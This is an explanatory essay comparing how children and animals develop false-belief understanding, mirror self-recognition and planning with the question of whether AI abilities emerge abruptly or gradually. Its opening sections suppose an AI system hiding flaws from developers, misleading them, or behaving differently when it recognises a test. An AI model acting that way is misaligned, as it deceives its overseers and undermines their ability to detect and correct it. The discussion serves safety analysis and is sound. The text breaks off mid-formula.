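# Child and animal development of self-awareness, mind-reading and planning as a guide to abrupt or gradual change in AI

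## What is being compared, and with which tests?

Young children begin to recognise themselves in a mirror, to understand that someone else can be mistaken, and to prepare for future events. Some other animals may be able to do some of this too. Developmental psychologists, who study how minds change with age, and comparative psychologists, who study minds across species, have argued for decades about how these abilities develop. Some think a child gains an ability abruptly, with very little in between, while others think it builds up over months or years through partial and unreliable forms.

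People who think about the risks of advanced AI ask much the same question about trained systems. They ask whether agency and self-knowledge would appear abruptly, missing from one version of a system and fully present in the next, or grow by degrees that developers could see. Agency here means pursuing goals through plans that run over many steps. Self-knowledge includes situational awareness, which is a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, such as the fact that someone is testing it.

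Whether an ability appears gradually or abruptly affects how many chances developers have to correct a mistake. If the ability to mislead developers grows slowly, early versions will do it clumsily and get caught. The developers can then work out what went wrong, change the training and test again. If the ability arrives all at once, every earlier test will find nothing, and the first system to fail will already be good at deception. The number of chances therefore depends on how long the change takes compared with the time between tests. A six-week change looks gradual with daily tests but abrupt with yearly ones. A system that can tell a test from ordinary use might also behave differently in the test, so an ability could grow gradually without tests revealing it. Researchers disagree about whether weak and visible forms of deception would come first.

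An AI system that hid a flaw from its developers would need rough equivalents of three abilities that psychologists have studied separately: tracking what other people believe, knowing facts about itself, and acting now to prepare for a later situation. Psychologists have a classic test for each ability in children or animals, and they have learned over many years how such tests can mislead.

### False-belief tasks

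Theory of mind is the ability to attribute desires, knowledge and beliefs to oneself and others and to predict behaviour from them. The phrase comes from an article of 1978 by David Premack and Guy Woodruff on chimpanzees, as Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985) recount in *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?*

A child can often predict what someone will do without considering what that person believes. Suppose Anna believes the milk is in the fridge, and it is. A child can predict where she will look just by thinking about where the milk is. Only when Anna is wrong does thinking about her belief lead to a different answer. The false-belief task therefore asks what someone will think or do when their belief no longer matches reality. Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001), in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*, regard success on it as compelling evidence that a child distinguishes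 the mind from the world.

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the first well-known version, the change-of-location task, in 1983. In the story as Wellman and colleagues retell it, a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in the kitchen cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to a drawer. The child is asked where Maxi will look for his chocolate when he comes back. A child who says "the cupboard" passes, and one who says "the drawer" fails. Guessing between the two places gives the right answer half the time, so researchers test whether scores are above or below 50%. A score far below 50% would mean that the children are following some rule, probably that people look for things where the things actually are.

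Wimmer and Perner also wanted to know whether a correct answer was more than a lucky guess. According to the abstract of their paper in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*, they continued the story by having the character try either to deceive a rival about where the object is or to tell a friend the truth. A child who understands the character's mistaken belief should predict that the character will send the rival to the object's actual location and the friend to the wrong one.

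The best-known version is simpler. Baron-Cohen and his colleagues adapted the test to compare autistic children with other children, and Bloom and German (2000) describe how this adaptation became the standard one. It uses two dolls, Sally and Anne. The experimenter first checks that the child knows which doll is which. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, Anne moves it to her own box, and Sally returns. The experimenter asks where Sally will look for her marble, then asks two control questions about where the marble really is and where it was in the beginning. A wrong answer about Sally counts as a failure to take her belief into account only if the child gets both controls right, since otherwise the child may have lost track of the marble. Baron-Cohen and his colleagues then repeated the scene with the marble going into the experimenter's pocket. This gave the child three places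 to point to, so the researchers could distinguish a child who points at the marble's true location from one who has a favourite spot or who points anywhere except the right place.

The unexpected-contents task does not use a story. An experimenter shows the child a familiar container, such as a crayon box, and asks what is inside. The child says crayons, but the box turns out to hold birthday candles. The experimenter closes it and asks what another person, who has never looked inside, will think it contains. The experimenter also asks what the child herself thought was in the box before it was opened. Sobel (2023), in *Growing out of your own mind*, calls these the "other" and "self" questions. The self question is especially relevant to a comparison that includes self-knowledge, because it requires the child to treat her earlier self as someone who was wrong.

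A child or animal may fail any of these tasks for more than one reason. Psychologists separate competence, what an individual is able to do, from performance, what it shows on a given test. Bloom and German point out that the Sally-Anne task requires more than the idea of a false belief. The child also has to follow two characters, work out that Sally could not have seen the move, and remember both locations. In *Three-year-olds' difficulty with false belief* (1987), Josef Perner, Susan Leekam and Heinz Wimmer compared the explanation that children lack the concept with three others: they forget the facts of the story, do not know the normal expectations that would mislead a person, or misunderstand the question. Baratgin, Dubois-Sage and colleagues argue for the last explanation in *Pragmatics in the False-Belief Task* (2020). A small child who hears an adult ask "Where will Maxi look?"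 may think the adult is checking, as a teacher would, whether she followed the story, and so report where the chocolate went.

If children have the concept of belief early and merely get better at coping with the test, then a sudden rise in scores reflects better memory or conversational skill and is little evidence of a jump in their understanding of belief.

### The mark test

The American psychologist Gordon Gallup published his test of self-recognition in 1970. After watching chimpanzees with mirrors, he was sure they had learned to recognise themselves, but, according to Nautilus' *What Do Animals See in a Mirror?*, he doubted that describing their behaviour would persuade other researchers. He needed something that an animal could do with a mirror only if it recognised the reflection as its own.

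Gallup's procedure in *Self-Recognition in Primates* starts with long exposure to a mirror. In the first experiment, Gallup then anaesthetised each chimpanzee and painted one eyebrow ridge and the tip of the opposite ear with a red dye that the animal could neither feel nor smell. After the animal wakes, the experimenter counts how often it touches the marked places, first without a mirror and then with one. Heyes (1995) treats this comparison as central to the method. Animals touch their faces anyway, and the count without a mirror measures how often, so only an increase once the mirror appears suggests that the animal has used the reflection to find something on its own body.

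Beulah Amsterdam independently devised a similar test for human infants and reported it in 1972. An adult typically wipes the child's face and leaves a dab of rouge on the nose, so no anaesthetic is needed. Bard, Todd and colleagues, in *Self-awareness in human and chimpanzee infants*, note that researchers studying animals then followed Gallup's model and its assumptions, while those studying children followed a different model. A result that counts as a pass in one field therefore may not count as one in the other.

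The mirror test measures only whether an individual uses its reflection to find a mark on its body that it cannot see directly. Researchers disagree about how much this has to do with self-awareness in any richer sense. An animal might pass by connecting the reflection with its body, yet have no idea of itself as a creature with a past or with opinions. A self-aware animal might also fail because it doesn't care about the mark.

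### The spoon test

Episodic foresight means imagining a specific future situation and acting now to prepare for it. In 2005 Endel Tulving, a psychologist of memory, proposed a test for it based on an Estonian children's story. A girl dreams that she is at a friend's birthday party, where the guests are served chocolate pudding, her favourite. Each guest needs her own spoon and the girl hasn't brought one, so she watches the others eat. The next evening she goes to bed clutching a spoon.

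Nothing in the bedroom requires a spoon. She needs it somewhere else, later, and she knows this because she remembers what happened before. Tulving thought that only humans could mentally travel in time like this, back to a remembered event and forward to an imagined one. According to *A spoon full of studies helps the comparison go down* (2014), he designed the test so that it could prove him wrong, and accepted that he would have to give up his view if an animal passed a suitable version.

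Researchers had to turn the story into a procedure. In a version for preschool children by Thomas Suddendorf and colleagues, an experimenter shows the child a locked box with a keyhole of a particular shape, such as a triangle, and a matching key. The child opens the box twice and gets a sticker each time. While the child is distracted, the experimenter swaps the key for a broken one, then shows the child that it no longer works. The child plays games in another room for 15 minutes. There the experimenter brings out four keys of different shapes and tells the child that she may take one back to the first room. The child passes if she chooses the triangular key.

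The usual version for apes differs in that the wait comes after the choice. The animal first learns to use a tool to get food from an apparatus. Later it chooses among several objects while it cannot use the apparatus, and it gets access only after a delay of perhaps an hour. It has to pick the right object, keep it and bring it back. Apes also get many trials, whereas children in these studies get one, so an ape has the chance to learn that a certain object leads to food.

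Atance, Ayson and Martin-Ordas (2023), in *Moving beyond “Spoon” tasks*, think that laboratory versions of the spoon test leave out part of the original story. Tulving's girl fetched the spoon without anyone suggesting it, but the child in the experiment is shown a row of objects and asked which one to take, which strongly hints that she should think about the future. She could also match a triangular key to a remembered triangular hole without picturing herself back in the first room. So a pass shows that a child can choose something useful for later when an adult sets up the choice, which may be much less than the girl does in the story.

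### Piaget's stages, and three claims about change

Much of the argument about sudden change goes back to Jean Piaget, the Swiss psychologist who dominated the study of children's thinking for much of the twentieth century. Piaget held that children pass through stages, periods in which their thinking about many subjects shares one underlying organisation. He described four. In the sensorimotor stage, infants know the world by acting on it. In the preoperational stage, children use symbols and language. In the concrete operational stage, which begins at around seven, they reason logically about things in front of them. In the formal operational stage, which comes in adolescence, they can also reason about things that are merely possible.

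Two of Piaget's tasks show why he grouped different abilities into a single stage. Baratgin and colleagues describe one in which a child sees five asters and three tulips and has to say whether there are more asters or more flowers. In another, an adult pours water from a wide glass into a narrow one and asks whether there is still the same amount. Piaget thought that a child who answers "more asters" and a child who thinks the taller column contains more water have the same difficulty, because neither can yet hold two aspects of a situation in mind together. If he was right, such errors should tend to disappear together as the child moves to the next stage. Piaget did allow for some variation, since he knew that children grasp the same principle earlier with some materials than with others.

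Talk of stages tends to carry three claims along together, and they need different evidence.

The first is that one ability always comes before another. For example, the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science states that children understand that two people can want different things before they understand that a person can believe something false. A fixed order doesn't show how quickly the abilities develop.

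Speed is a separate matter, and it has a number attached. Let *p* be the probability that a child answers correctly at age *t*, and suppose that it follows the S-shaped logistic curve

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀)))

where *t*₀ is the age at which the child is right half the time and *k* sets the steepness. The climb from 10% to 90% takes about 4.4/*k*. If *k* is 0.2 per month, that is 22 months; if *k* is 4 per month, it is a little over a month. Both curves are continuous. However steep the slope, the child passes through being right 30%, 50% and 70% of the time, and nothing in the curve prevents her from staying for a while at any of those levels.

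The third claim concerns a discontinuity, which is a jump between two stable states with no stable state between them. A dimmer switch turned from dark to bright in a tenth of a second still changes continuously, because it could have been stopped anywhere on the way. A rocker switch pressed slowly does nothing for a while, then snaps over, and it can't rest halfway. Speed alone can't distinguish the two, because an observer who looks only before and after sees the same thing. Nor can a single pass-or-fail question, since its result has to flip at some point even if the ability behind it grew evenly. The mathematics of such jumps predicts other observable signs, known as catastrophe flags.

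The vocabulary of the field blurs these distinctions. Sommerville, Bernstein and Meltzoff (2013) report that many researchers see a "qualitative shift" in children's understanding of belief. This means a difference in kind, in which children who used to explain people's actions by their desires and the actual situation now also explain them by their beliefs. The change could still be gradual, if for a year a child reasons in the new way on some occasions and in the old way on others. Comparative psychologists use "discontinuity" in yet another sense. *A spoon full of studies helps the comparison go down* uses it for a gap between species, as opposed to Darwin's view that human and animal minds differ only in degree. Such a gap between living apes and living humans is not evidence of whether any individual developed abruptly.

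### How a language model is made

A language model is a neural network. It uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn a stretch of text into a prediction of what comes next. The weights start out random. In pretraining, a program feeds the network an enormous quantity of text, compares each prediction with the word or piece of a word that actually follows, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. In post-training, developers adjust the weights further to shape how the model behaves. They use examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, which makes a kind of response more likely when it receives a high score.

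During training, developers periodically save a copy of all the model's weights, called a checkpoint. Researchers can return to a checkpoint years later and give it a test that nobody had thought of when it was saved. The starting weights and the order of the training texts are random, and a number called the random seed determines both. Training again with a different seed but everything else unchanged produces a different model, much like another individual with the same upbringing.

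Change in AI can be gradual or abrupt on two timescales. The first is the training of a single model, from checkpoint to checkpoint, which is the closer parallel to a child growing up. The second is the sequence of released models, which usually differ in size, data and method. An ability could emerge smoothly during every training run and still seem abrupt to people who see only the finished models. A jump partway through one run could also be invisible on a chart with a single point for each release.

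## Does false-belief understanding arrive suddenly in each child?

Most three-year-olds fail false-belief tasks and most five-year-olds pass them. Many experiments have confirmed this, but few tested the same child repeatedly. The rest compare groups of different ages, so they don't show how any one child gets from failing to passing.

### The curve for groups of children

Wellman and colleagues combined the results of 178 studies containing 591 conditions. A condition was typically a group of children of similar age who took one version of the task, and its score was the proportion of false-belief questions they answered correctly. The researchers drew the age curve from 362 well-controlled conditions that asked about someone else's belief. Children answered about 20% of the questions correctly at 30 months, 50% at 44 months and about 75% at 56 months.

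If *p* is the proportion of correct answers, the line they fitted was

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = 0.09 × (age in months) − 3.96

This is the logistic curve from the previous section with *k* = 0.09 per month, so the climb from 10% to 90% takes about 49 months. Yet Wellman and colleagues describe performance as changing rapidly between three and four and a half. They mean that scores were significantly below 50% up to 41 months and significantly above it from 48 months. But those ages depend partly on how much data the researchers had. More studies would move both closer to 44 months without any child having developed faster.

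The researchers also checked which features of the task affected scores. It made no difference whether the character was a puppet, a real person or someone on video, or whether the experimenter asked where he would look or what he would think. The change-of-location and unexpected-contents tasks were about equally hard. Four changes did help:

| Change to the task | Multiplies the odds of a correct answer by | Score at 44 months, instead of 50% |
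|---|---|---|
| The story says that someone moved the object to trick the character | 1.90 | 66% |
| The child helps to move or swap the object | 1.96 | 66% |
| The experimenter states the character's belief or shows it in a picture | 1.92 | 66% |
| The object is gone by the time of the question | 2.17 | 68% |

Each of these features raised the odds of a correct answer by a similar factor at every age. If three-year-olds understood false beliefs and merely found the task confusing, as the performance account holds, an easier version should help them more than it helps older children, and should lift their scores above 50%. Wellman and colleagues estimated that even if the story involved a trick, the experimenter stated the belief and the object was gone, children would score reliably above chance only from 40 months. The effect of one feature did vary with age. Mentioning the time, as in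 "When Maxi comes back, where will he look first?", helped only the older children, which is the opposite of what the performance account predicts.

Wellman and colleagues concluded that children's concept of belief really changes in the preschool years. Scholl and Leslie (2001), in *Minds, Modules, and Meta-Analysis*, thought the work was useful as a method but made no theoretical progress on the mechanisms behind theory of mind. Either way, a curve for groups can't show how quickly each child changes.

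### Why a smooth average settles nothing

Suppose every child switches overnight from always failing false-belief tests to always passing them, and the ages at which they switch follow a bell curve with an average of 50 months and a standard deviation of 6 months. Then 16% of children pass at 44 months, 50% at 50 months and 84% at 56 months. The group's pass rate rises smoothly with age, although no child improved gradually.

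Now suppose that every child improves gradually instead of switching. Each has a 16% chance of passing at 44 months, 50% at 50 months and 84% at 56 months. The group curve is the same.

Testing each child twice at 50 months distinguishes the two cases. If children switch suddenly, half pass both tests and half fail both. If every child has an independent 50% chance of passing each test, a quarter pass both, a quarter fail both, and half pass only one.

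There is a general formula behind this. Suppose that children of the same age have different chances of passing, with an average of *m* and a variance of *v*. If each child's two answers are independent given her own chance of passing, the expected share of split results is

2*m*(1 − *m*) − 2*v*

With one test per child, a researcher learns only *m*. The two stories differ only in *v*, which is 0 if all the children have the same chance of passing and 0.25 if half are certain to pass and half are certain to fail.

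The contrast would be less clear in real children, because they sometimes slip or guess. Suppose children who had switched still failed each task 10% of the time, and those who hadn't yet switched passed each task 10% of the time. Then 18% would pass one of two tasks and fail the other, even if every child switched suddenly.

Some real data come close to this test. Sobel analysed answers from 1,231 children aged three to five (average 51 months) to both the "other" and the "self" question of the unexpected-contents task. About 35% got one right and one wrong, which is well above zero and well below half. The result is hard to interpret because the sample mixes ages and the questions may not be equally difficult. Sobel found that the youngest children did slightly better on the question about themselves, and the older ones on the question about someone else. A child might therefore have suddenly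 started passing one question but not yet the other.

*Bayesian change-point analysis reveals developmental change in a classic theory of mind task* (Baker, Leslie and colleagues, 2016) credits W. K. Estes with warning in 1956 against drawing conclusions about individuals from group averages. At the time, many studies of rats and other animals had produced smooth learning curves, which fit the theory that each trial strengthens a response a little. According to the paper, the individual animals had learned suddenly but at different times, so only the average curve was smooth. Group averages can also hide children who reach milestones in an unusual order, and averaging results across neural networks trained from different random seeds could hide jumps in individual networks.

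### Testing the same children every month

A microgenetic study tests the same individuals often during the period when researchers expect them to change. In *A longitudinal, microgenetic study of the emergence of false belief understanding*, Flynn, O'Malley and Wood (2004) tested 21 preschool children on false beliefs every four weeks for six sessions. They also measured inhibition, the ability to hold back a tempting response. Most of the children did well on the inhibition test before they understood false beliefs well, and their inhibition improved relatively gradually. On false beliefs, they went from failing consistently to a period of unstable performance. As a group the children improved steadily, but nine of the 21 began to pass the tasks and later failed them again, according to Baker and colleagues.

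Flynn studied 42 children in *A microgenetic investigation of stability and continuity in theory of mind development*. She gave some of them eight theory-of-mind tests every four weeks. A control group took the tests only in the first and last sessions, which is the usual way to avoid mistaking the effects of practice for development. She concluded that children come to understand false beliefs gradually. Baker and colleagues report that 37% of the changes from one session to the next were improvements and 24% were declines. Very few children went straight from failing everything to passing everything.

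Baker and colleagues also count a 2006 microgenetic study by Jennifer Amsterlaw and Henry Wellman among those in which individual children's results often varied. They criticise all of these studies for analysing individual children's records with statistics designed for groups. This made it hard to tell whether a child who passed in March and failed in April had really changed or had just been lucky in March.

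### Looking for a change in one child's record

Baker and colleagues wanted a method that could answer that question for each child. They tested 52 children in New Jersey and Bristol, aged 34 to 62 months at the start. Sessions were about four weeks apart and usually contained two or three false-belief trials. The average child completed 21 trials in all. The stories and objects changed every time, and nobody told the children whether they were right. The change-of-location stories had three hiding places, so a child who pointed at random would pass only a third of the time.

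The researchers plotted each child's results as a cumulative record, a line that moves one step right for every trial and one step up for every pass. The line is flat for a child who always fails and climbs at a roughly constant slope for one who passes half the time. If a child's probability of passing changes, the line bends.

A computer program then compared two descriptions of the record. In one, the probability of passing stays the same throughout, and in the other it changes once, at some trial. A Bayes factor of 3 in favour of a change means that the child's results are three times as probable under the second description as under the first. By convention, researchers call anything below 3 weak evidence, 3 to 10 substantial and more than 10 strong. Unlike an ordinary significance test, the method can also produce evidence that nothing changed.

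A description with a change in it has an unfair advantage, because it has three adjustable numbers (the probability before, the probability after and the point of change) where the other has one. The Bayes factor corrects for this by averaging over all the values these numbers could take, instead of using only the values that fit best. In the simplest version of the calculation, every probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand. If nothing changes, the chance of getting one particular sequence of *n* trials with *s* passes is then

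*s*! (*n* − *s*)! / (*n* + 1)!

For the model in which a child's pass rate changes, we calculate the probability of the results before and after the change separately, multiply the two, and average the products over every point where the change could have happened. A child who fails ten trials and then passes ten gives a Bayes factor of about 2,000 in favour of a change, meaning the results are about 2,000 times more probable under this model than under the one without a change.

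Nine of the 52 children passed their first three trials and had probably changed before the study began. The other 43, whom Baker and colleagues call potential improvers, divided as follows:

| Evidence in the child's record | Children |
|---|---|
| Substantial evidence of a change | 9 |
| Weak evidence of a change | 9 |
| Substantial evidence of no change | 4 |
| Weak evidence of no change | 19 |
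| No evidence either way | 2 |

Of the nine children with substantial evidence of a change, three clearly went from almost always failing to almost always passing, and two more may have done so. Those five are about 12% of the 43 children. The other four changed in different ways. For example, one went from passing 12% of the time to passing 50%, and another from 40% to 100%. The estimated age at which the change happened averaged 50 months, with a standard deviation of 6 months, as in the invented example above.

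Many other children performed inconsistently for months. Of the 19 with weak evidence of no change, ten passed between 10% and 90% of their trials without any clear trend. Some children stayed in this state for a year or more. Two children both passed about half of their trials overall, but one had jumped from failing to passing, while the other was inconsistent throughout. Their totals alone would not have shown this difference.

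The instability doesn't seem to come from children losing interest in the stories. Five of them also heard versions in which the character saw the object being moved and so had a true belief, and their accuracy on those stayed high.

Baker and colleagues think children may have the underlying competence while the mental resources they need to use it, such as inhibition, fluctuate from day to day. Co-author Alan Leslie had been developing this kind of explanation for years. The records are compatible with it but don't rule out the alternatives. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that no existing theory firmly predicted the shape of change in an individual child.

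### Why most of the records were inconclusive

About two thirds of the 43 records gave only weak evidence or none, mainly because it is very hard to confirm with 20 or so trials that a child who sometimes passes and sometimes fails has a steady pass rate. In the simple calculation above, a child who fails all 20 trials gives a Bayes factor of nearly 4 in favour of no change. A child who strictly alternates between failing and passing gives one of only about 1.5, even though her pass rate stays at 50% throughout. Ten passes in 20 trials fit a constant 50% chance of passing, but they also fit a chance that rose from 40% to 60%. All four children with substantial evidence of no change failed almost every trial.

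The estimated change came at around the eighth trial in the records with weak evidence of a change, compared with the twelfth to fifteenth in those with substantial evidence. If a child changes soon after the study begins, researchers have too few earlier results to show how she performed before. Baker and colleagues recommend starting before the third birthday and testing more often than once a month.

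The study therefore does not show that 88% of children develop gradually. Some of the inconclusive records may contain a sudden change that the method could not confirm, and some children may have changed suddenly after the study ended.

Gradual change can just as easily be mistaken for abrupt change. The program compared a step with a flat line, and no record needed a second step, but it had no way to describe steady improvement. A step would also fit better than a flat line if a child's chance of passing rose slowly from 10% to 90%, so the better fit shows that a child changed but not how abruptly.

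Even the floor-to-ceiling cases are sudden only in a limited sense. Baker and colleagues use "sudden" for a change that falls between one trial and the next, and sessions could be up to six weeks apart. A child who wavered for three weeks between visits and then settled would appear to have changed in a single step. They cite research on infants' motor skills by Karen Adolph and colleagues, in which 84% of the records showed a skill coming and going when observations were daily. When the researchers kept only monthly observations, the figure fell to 9%.

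The long unstable periods are harder to reconcile with a jump, because more frequent testing would not remove them. A jump has no stable state between its two ends, yet some children spent months passing about half of the time. The change could still be a jump if a child has two distinct ways of answering, one based on where the object is and one based on what the character believes, and uses one or the other on different days. Each answer would then be all or nothing, and only how often the child used each one would change gradually. A pass-or-fail task can't distinguish this from a half-formed understanding, because it can't record a half-right answer.

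### Scoring the answers in centimetres

Sommerville, Bernstein and Meltzoff, in *Measuring Beliefs in Centimeters*, designed a task that allows half-right answers. It uses one long container filled with polystyrene pieces instead of two boxes. In one story, a father buries a flower in a planter and goes to fetch a shovel. While he is away, his daughter moves the flower up to 36 cm along the planter. The participant spends 45 seconds on a picture puzzle, then points to where the father will look. The experimenter measures how far the answer has shifted from where the father buried the flower towards where it is now.

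The shift was largest in three-year-olds, smaller in five-year-olds and smallest in adults, though adults still showed some when the two spots were 36 cm apart. The shift almost disappeared in a control version in which the daughter buried a different object at the second spot, so a second hiding place alone was not enough to mislead people. Children who passed the ordinary change-of-location task also tended to have smaller shifts, even after the researchers controlled for age.

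Pass-or-fail scoring could make a gradual improvement of this kind look sudden. Suppose that a child's answer starts at the object's real location and moves 2 cm a month towards the correct spot, 36 cm away. If she had to choose between two boxes, one at each spot, and picked the one nearer to her answer, she would fail for nine months and pass every month after that. Bernstein, Coolin and colleagues argue in *False-belief reasoning from 3 to 92 years of age* that the standard tasks can make differences of degree look like differences in kind.

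Whether preschoolers actually improve in this way is another matter. Bernstein and colleagues reanalysed a second sandbox experiment, which used a shorter delay of 20 seconds. With the two spots about 36 cm apart, three-year-olds missed by an average of 32 cm and five-year-olds by 27 cm. That looks like gradual movement, but most individual answers were close to one spot or the other:

| Where children pointed when asked about the false belief | Age 3 | Age 5 |
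|---|---|---|
| Near the correct spot | 13% | 25% |
| In between | 22% | 9% |
| Near the object's real location | 65% | 66% |

So the average in centimetres comes largely from mixing right answers with completely wrong ones, which is the averaging problem again. Bernstein and colleagues interpret the answers in between as signs that understanding false beliefs is a matter of degree. But children pointed in between slightly more often when asked where the character had put the object, a question that requires no thought about beliefs. Many of the in-between answers may just reflect a vague memory of the spot.

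Memory explained most of the children's errors. On the plain memory question, three-year-olds missed by 25 cm and five-year-olds by 23 cm. Subtracting this leaves about 6 cm of error at three and 5 cm at five that thinking about someone else's belief might explain. Bernstein and colleagues found no reliable difference between the ages, and they suggest that the standard tasks may exaggerate how much false-belief reasoning improves between three and five. However, this comparison included only 43 preschoolers, and their memory errors already covered about two thirds of the distance between the spots, which left little room for a further difference to appear.

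## Do children everywhere reach the milestones in the same order?

A child who fails a false-belief task may still know that her brother likes a food she hates, or that someone who hasn't looked inside a box doesn't know what is in it. If children's understanding of minds develops in stages, they should gain insights like these in a fixed order. Psychologists have tested this in several countries, mostly with five tasks that Henry Wellman and David Liu published as a scale in 2004.

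### The five tasks

Wellman and Liu tested 75 preschool children in the United States. American children tend to find the tasks harder in this order:

| Task | What the child does |
|---|---|
| Diverse desires | Says whether she would rather have a biscuit or a carrot, hears that a character prefers the other one, and predicts which he will choose |
| Diverse beliefs | Guesses which of two places a lost cat is in, hears that a character thinks it is in the other place, and predicts where the character will look |
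| Knowledge access | Sees what is in a closed drawer, then says whether a character who has never looked inside knows what is there |
| False belief | Does the unexpected-contents task, answering the question about another person |
| Hidden emotion | Hears about a boy who is upset but doesn't want anyone to notice, then says how he feels and how he will try to look |

The diverse-beliefs task is easier than the false-belief task because the child doesn't know where the cat is, so she has no fact to set aside when she predicts what the character will do.

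Peterson, Wellman and Slaughter (2012), in *The Mind Behind the Message*, explain that the tasks closely match one another in language, procedure and scoring, so one is less likely to be harder merely because its story is longer. All five use toy figures or drawings, and a child passes a task only if she also answers its control questions correctly. Each insight gets a single task, so the whole set takes about 15 minutes.

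### How strict is the order?

Wellman and Liu used a Guttman scale, named after the sociologist Louis Guttman. In a perfect Guttman scale, anyone who passes a task also passes every easier one, so you can work out which tasks a child passed from the number passed. Five pass-or-fail tasks allow 2⁵ = 32 patterns of results, but only six fit a strict order: passing none, only the easiest, the easiest two, and so on up to all five.

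About four in five of the 75 children showed one of the six patterns. If a coin toss decided whether a child passed each task, 6 in 32 children, or 19%, would. That baseline is too low because it ignores how much the tasks differ in difficulty. If 95%, 85%, 75%, 60% and 30% of children passed the five tasks, and passing one had nothing to do with passing another, about 60% of the children would still fit the order, because most of them would pass the easy tasks and fail the hardest.

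The remaining one in five might have learned things in a different order, or they might have slipped or made a lucky guess. If a child understands only the three easiest of the five tasks, and has a 7% chance on each task of giving an answer that doesn't reflect what she understands, she will break the order about one time in five. So the exceptions are compatible with every child following the same path, though one session with one task per insight can't show that every child does.

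The Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, allows for such slips. It gives each child an ability *a* and each task a difficulty *d*, and the probability that the child passes is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*a* − *d*)))

This is the same S-shaped curve as before, with ability in place of age. A child whose ability equals the difficulty of a task passes it half the time.

Now take two tasks with difficulties *d*₁ and *d*₂, where the second is harder. A child may pass only the easier one, or she may pass only the harder one and break the order. The first result is more likely than the second by a factor of

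e^(*d*₂ − *d*₁)

The child's ability cancels out, so the factor is the same for a beginner as for a child near the top of the scale. If the difficulties are 2 apart, children who pass only one of the tasks will pass the easier one about seven times as often as the harder one. If they are 0.2 apart, the factor is only about 1.2, and a small change in the difficulty of either task could reverse the order.

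### Beijing and Iran

In *Scaling of Theory-of-Mind Understandings in Chinese Children* (2006), Wellman and his colleagues compared 140 children in Beijing with 135 English-speaking children in the United States and Australia. Both groups found diverse desires the easiest of the five tasks, false belief the second hardest and hidden emotion the hardest. On the other two tasks, the English-speaking children passed diverse beliefs before knowledge access, while the children in Beijing passed knowledge access first.

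Shahaeian, Peterson and colleagues (2011), in *Culture and the sequence of steps in theory of mind development*, gave the same tasks to 58 Iranian and 77 Australian children aged three to six. As predicted, the Iranian children followed the Chinese order. The two groups mastered the tasks at about the same overall rate, so the Iranian children were not simply behind. In a later paper, *Knowledge and belief understanding among Iranian and Australian preschool children*, Shahaeian, Nielsen and colleagues again describe Iranian children as slower than Australian ones to acknowledge that people hold different beliefs.

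The order of the tasks in the middle of the scale seems to be the least consistent elsewhere too. *Theory of Mind and Reading Comprehension in Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing Signing Children* found no difference in difficulty between diverse beliefs and knowledge access among deaf children in Sweden who used sign language. Peterson and colleagues confirmed an earlier finding that autistic children master the tasks in a different order from other children.

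In *Age-Related Changes in Theory of Mind in Middle Childhood*, Wang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) compared 126 Chinese and 83 Australian children. These children were past the preschool years and took more advanced tests, so the comparison doesn't show whether children in the two countries reach the five early steps in the same order.

### Does upbringing explain the difference?

Shahaeian and colleagues attribute the Iranian order to upbringing in a collectivist culture, which puts the family or group before the individual. They say children there are expected to respect their parents, avoid disputes and acquire knowledge. These children might hear a lot about who knows what but get little practice with the idea that two people can reasonably disagree. Australian or American children, whose parents ask what they think and argue with them about it, would get more practice.

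The strongest support for this explanation is that it predicted the Iranian result in advance. Iran and China differ in language, religion and much else, yet children in both depart from the Western order in the same way. But this evidence comes from comparing only a few countries. To test the explanation properly, researchers would need to measure how individual parents talk to their children, then see whether children in the same country who hear more about knowledge and less about differences of opinion are more likely to follow the Chinese and Iranian order.

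In the 2011 comparison, having a sibling made no difference in either country to the order in which children reached the milestones. This is slightly at odds with the explanation, because siblings presumably give a child plenty of experience of disagreement. Australian children with a sibling did progress faster overall.

There is better evidence that parents affect how well children do. Hughes, Devine and Wang (2017), in *Does Parental Mind‐Mindedness Account for Cross‐Cultural Differences in Preschoolers’ Theory of Mind?*, studied 120 parents and children in the United Kingdom and 121 in Hong Kong. Mind-mindedness is a parent's tendency to see and describe a child in terms of her thoughts and feelings. British parents showed more of it and their children scored higher on theory of mind, and the difference between the parents accounted for the difference between the children. Within each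 place, children of more mind-minded parents also tended to score higher. These findings are correlations, however, and they concern how well the children did, which could differ between two places even if children in both reached the milestones in the same order.

So I think upbringing is a plausible explanation of the reversed order, but researchers have hardly tested it. Alternatively, children in Beijing may understand that people can disagree but misread the question. When an adult says that a character thinks the cat is somewhere else, a child used to deferring to adults could take this as a correction of her own guess.

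### Following the same children

All of these comparisons tested children of different ages once each, so the order they found describes groups rather than individual children. Fang, Wellman and colleagues (2009), in *Longitudinal Perspectives*, gave the five tasks to 31 Beijing children at age three and again at four, and to 25 of them again at five. Most children's scores rose, few fell, and the children generally began to pass the tasks in the order the earlier comparison found in Beijing.

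Wellman, Fang and Peterson (2011), in *Sequential Progressions in a Theory of Mind Scale*, retested 92 children: 30 American preschoolers, 31 Chinese preschoolers and 31 deaf children. The order in which children began to pass the tasks over time again matched the order in the group comparisons. The Chinese group may well be the same children as in the Beijing study, so the two results are probably not independent. Wellman and Peterson (2018), in *Longitudinal Theory of Mind (ToM) Development From Preschool to Adolescence*, followed 107 children aged 3 to 13 and found that the order still held with a sixth, harder step, understanding sarcasm.

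Falling scores were rare in Beijing but common in Flynn's monthly tests, probably because yearly visits miss most of a child's wavering.

Flynn also found that children's explanations of a character's actions changed in order. Children first referred to the real situation, then went through a period of confusion in which they gave no explanation, and finally referred to the character's false belief. The period of confusion is a reason to doubt that children simply swap one complete way of thinking for another.

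### A fixed order without stages

A child who practises the high jump and improves by a millimetre a day will clear a bar at 60 cm first, then one at 70 cm, then one at 80 cm. Every other child will clear them in the same order. The order comes from the heights of the bars, so it doesn't show that jumping develops in three stages.

The same thing happens in the Rasch model. Suppose that a child's ability grows evenly with age:

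*a* = 0.1 × (age in months − 48)

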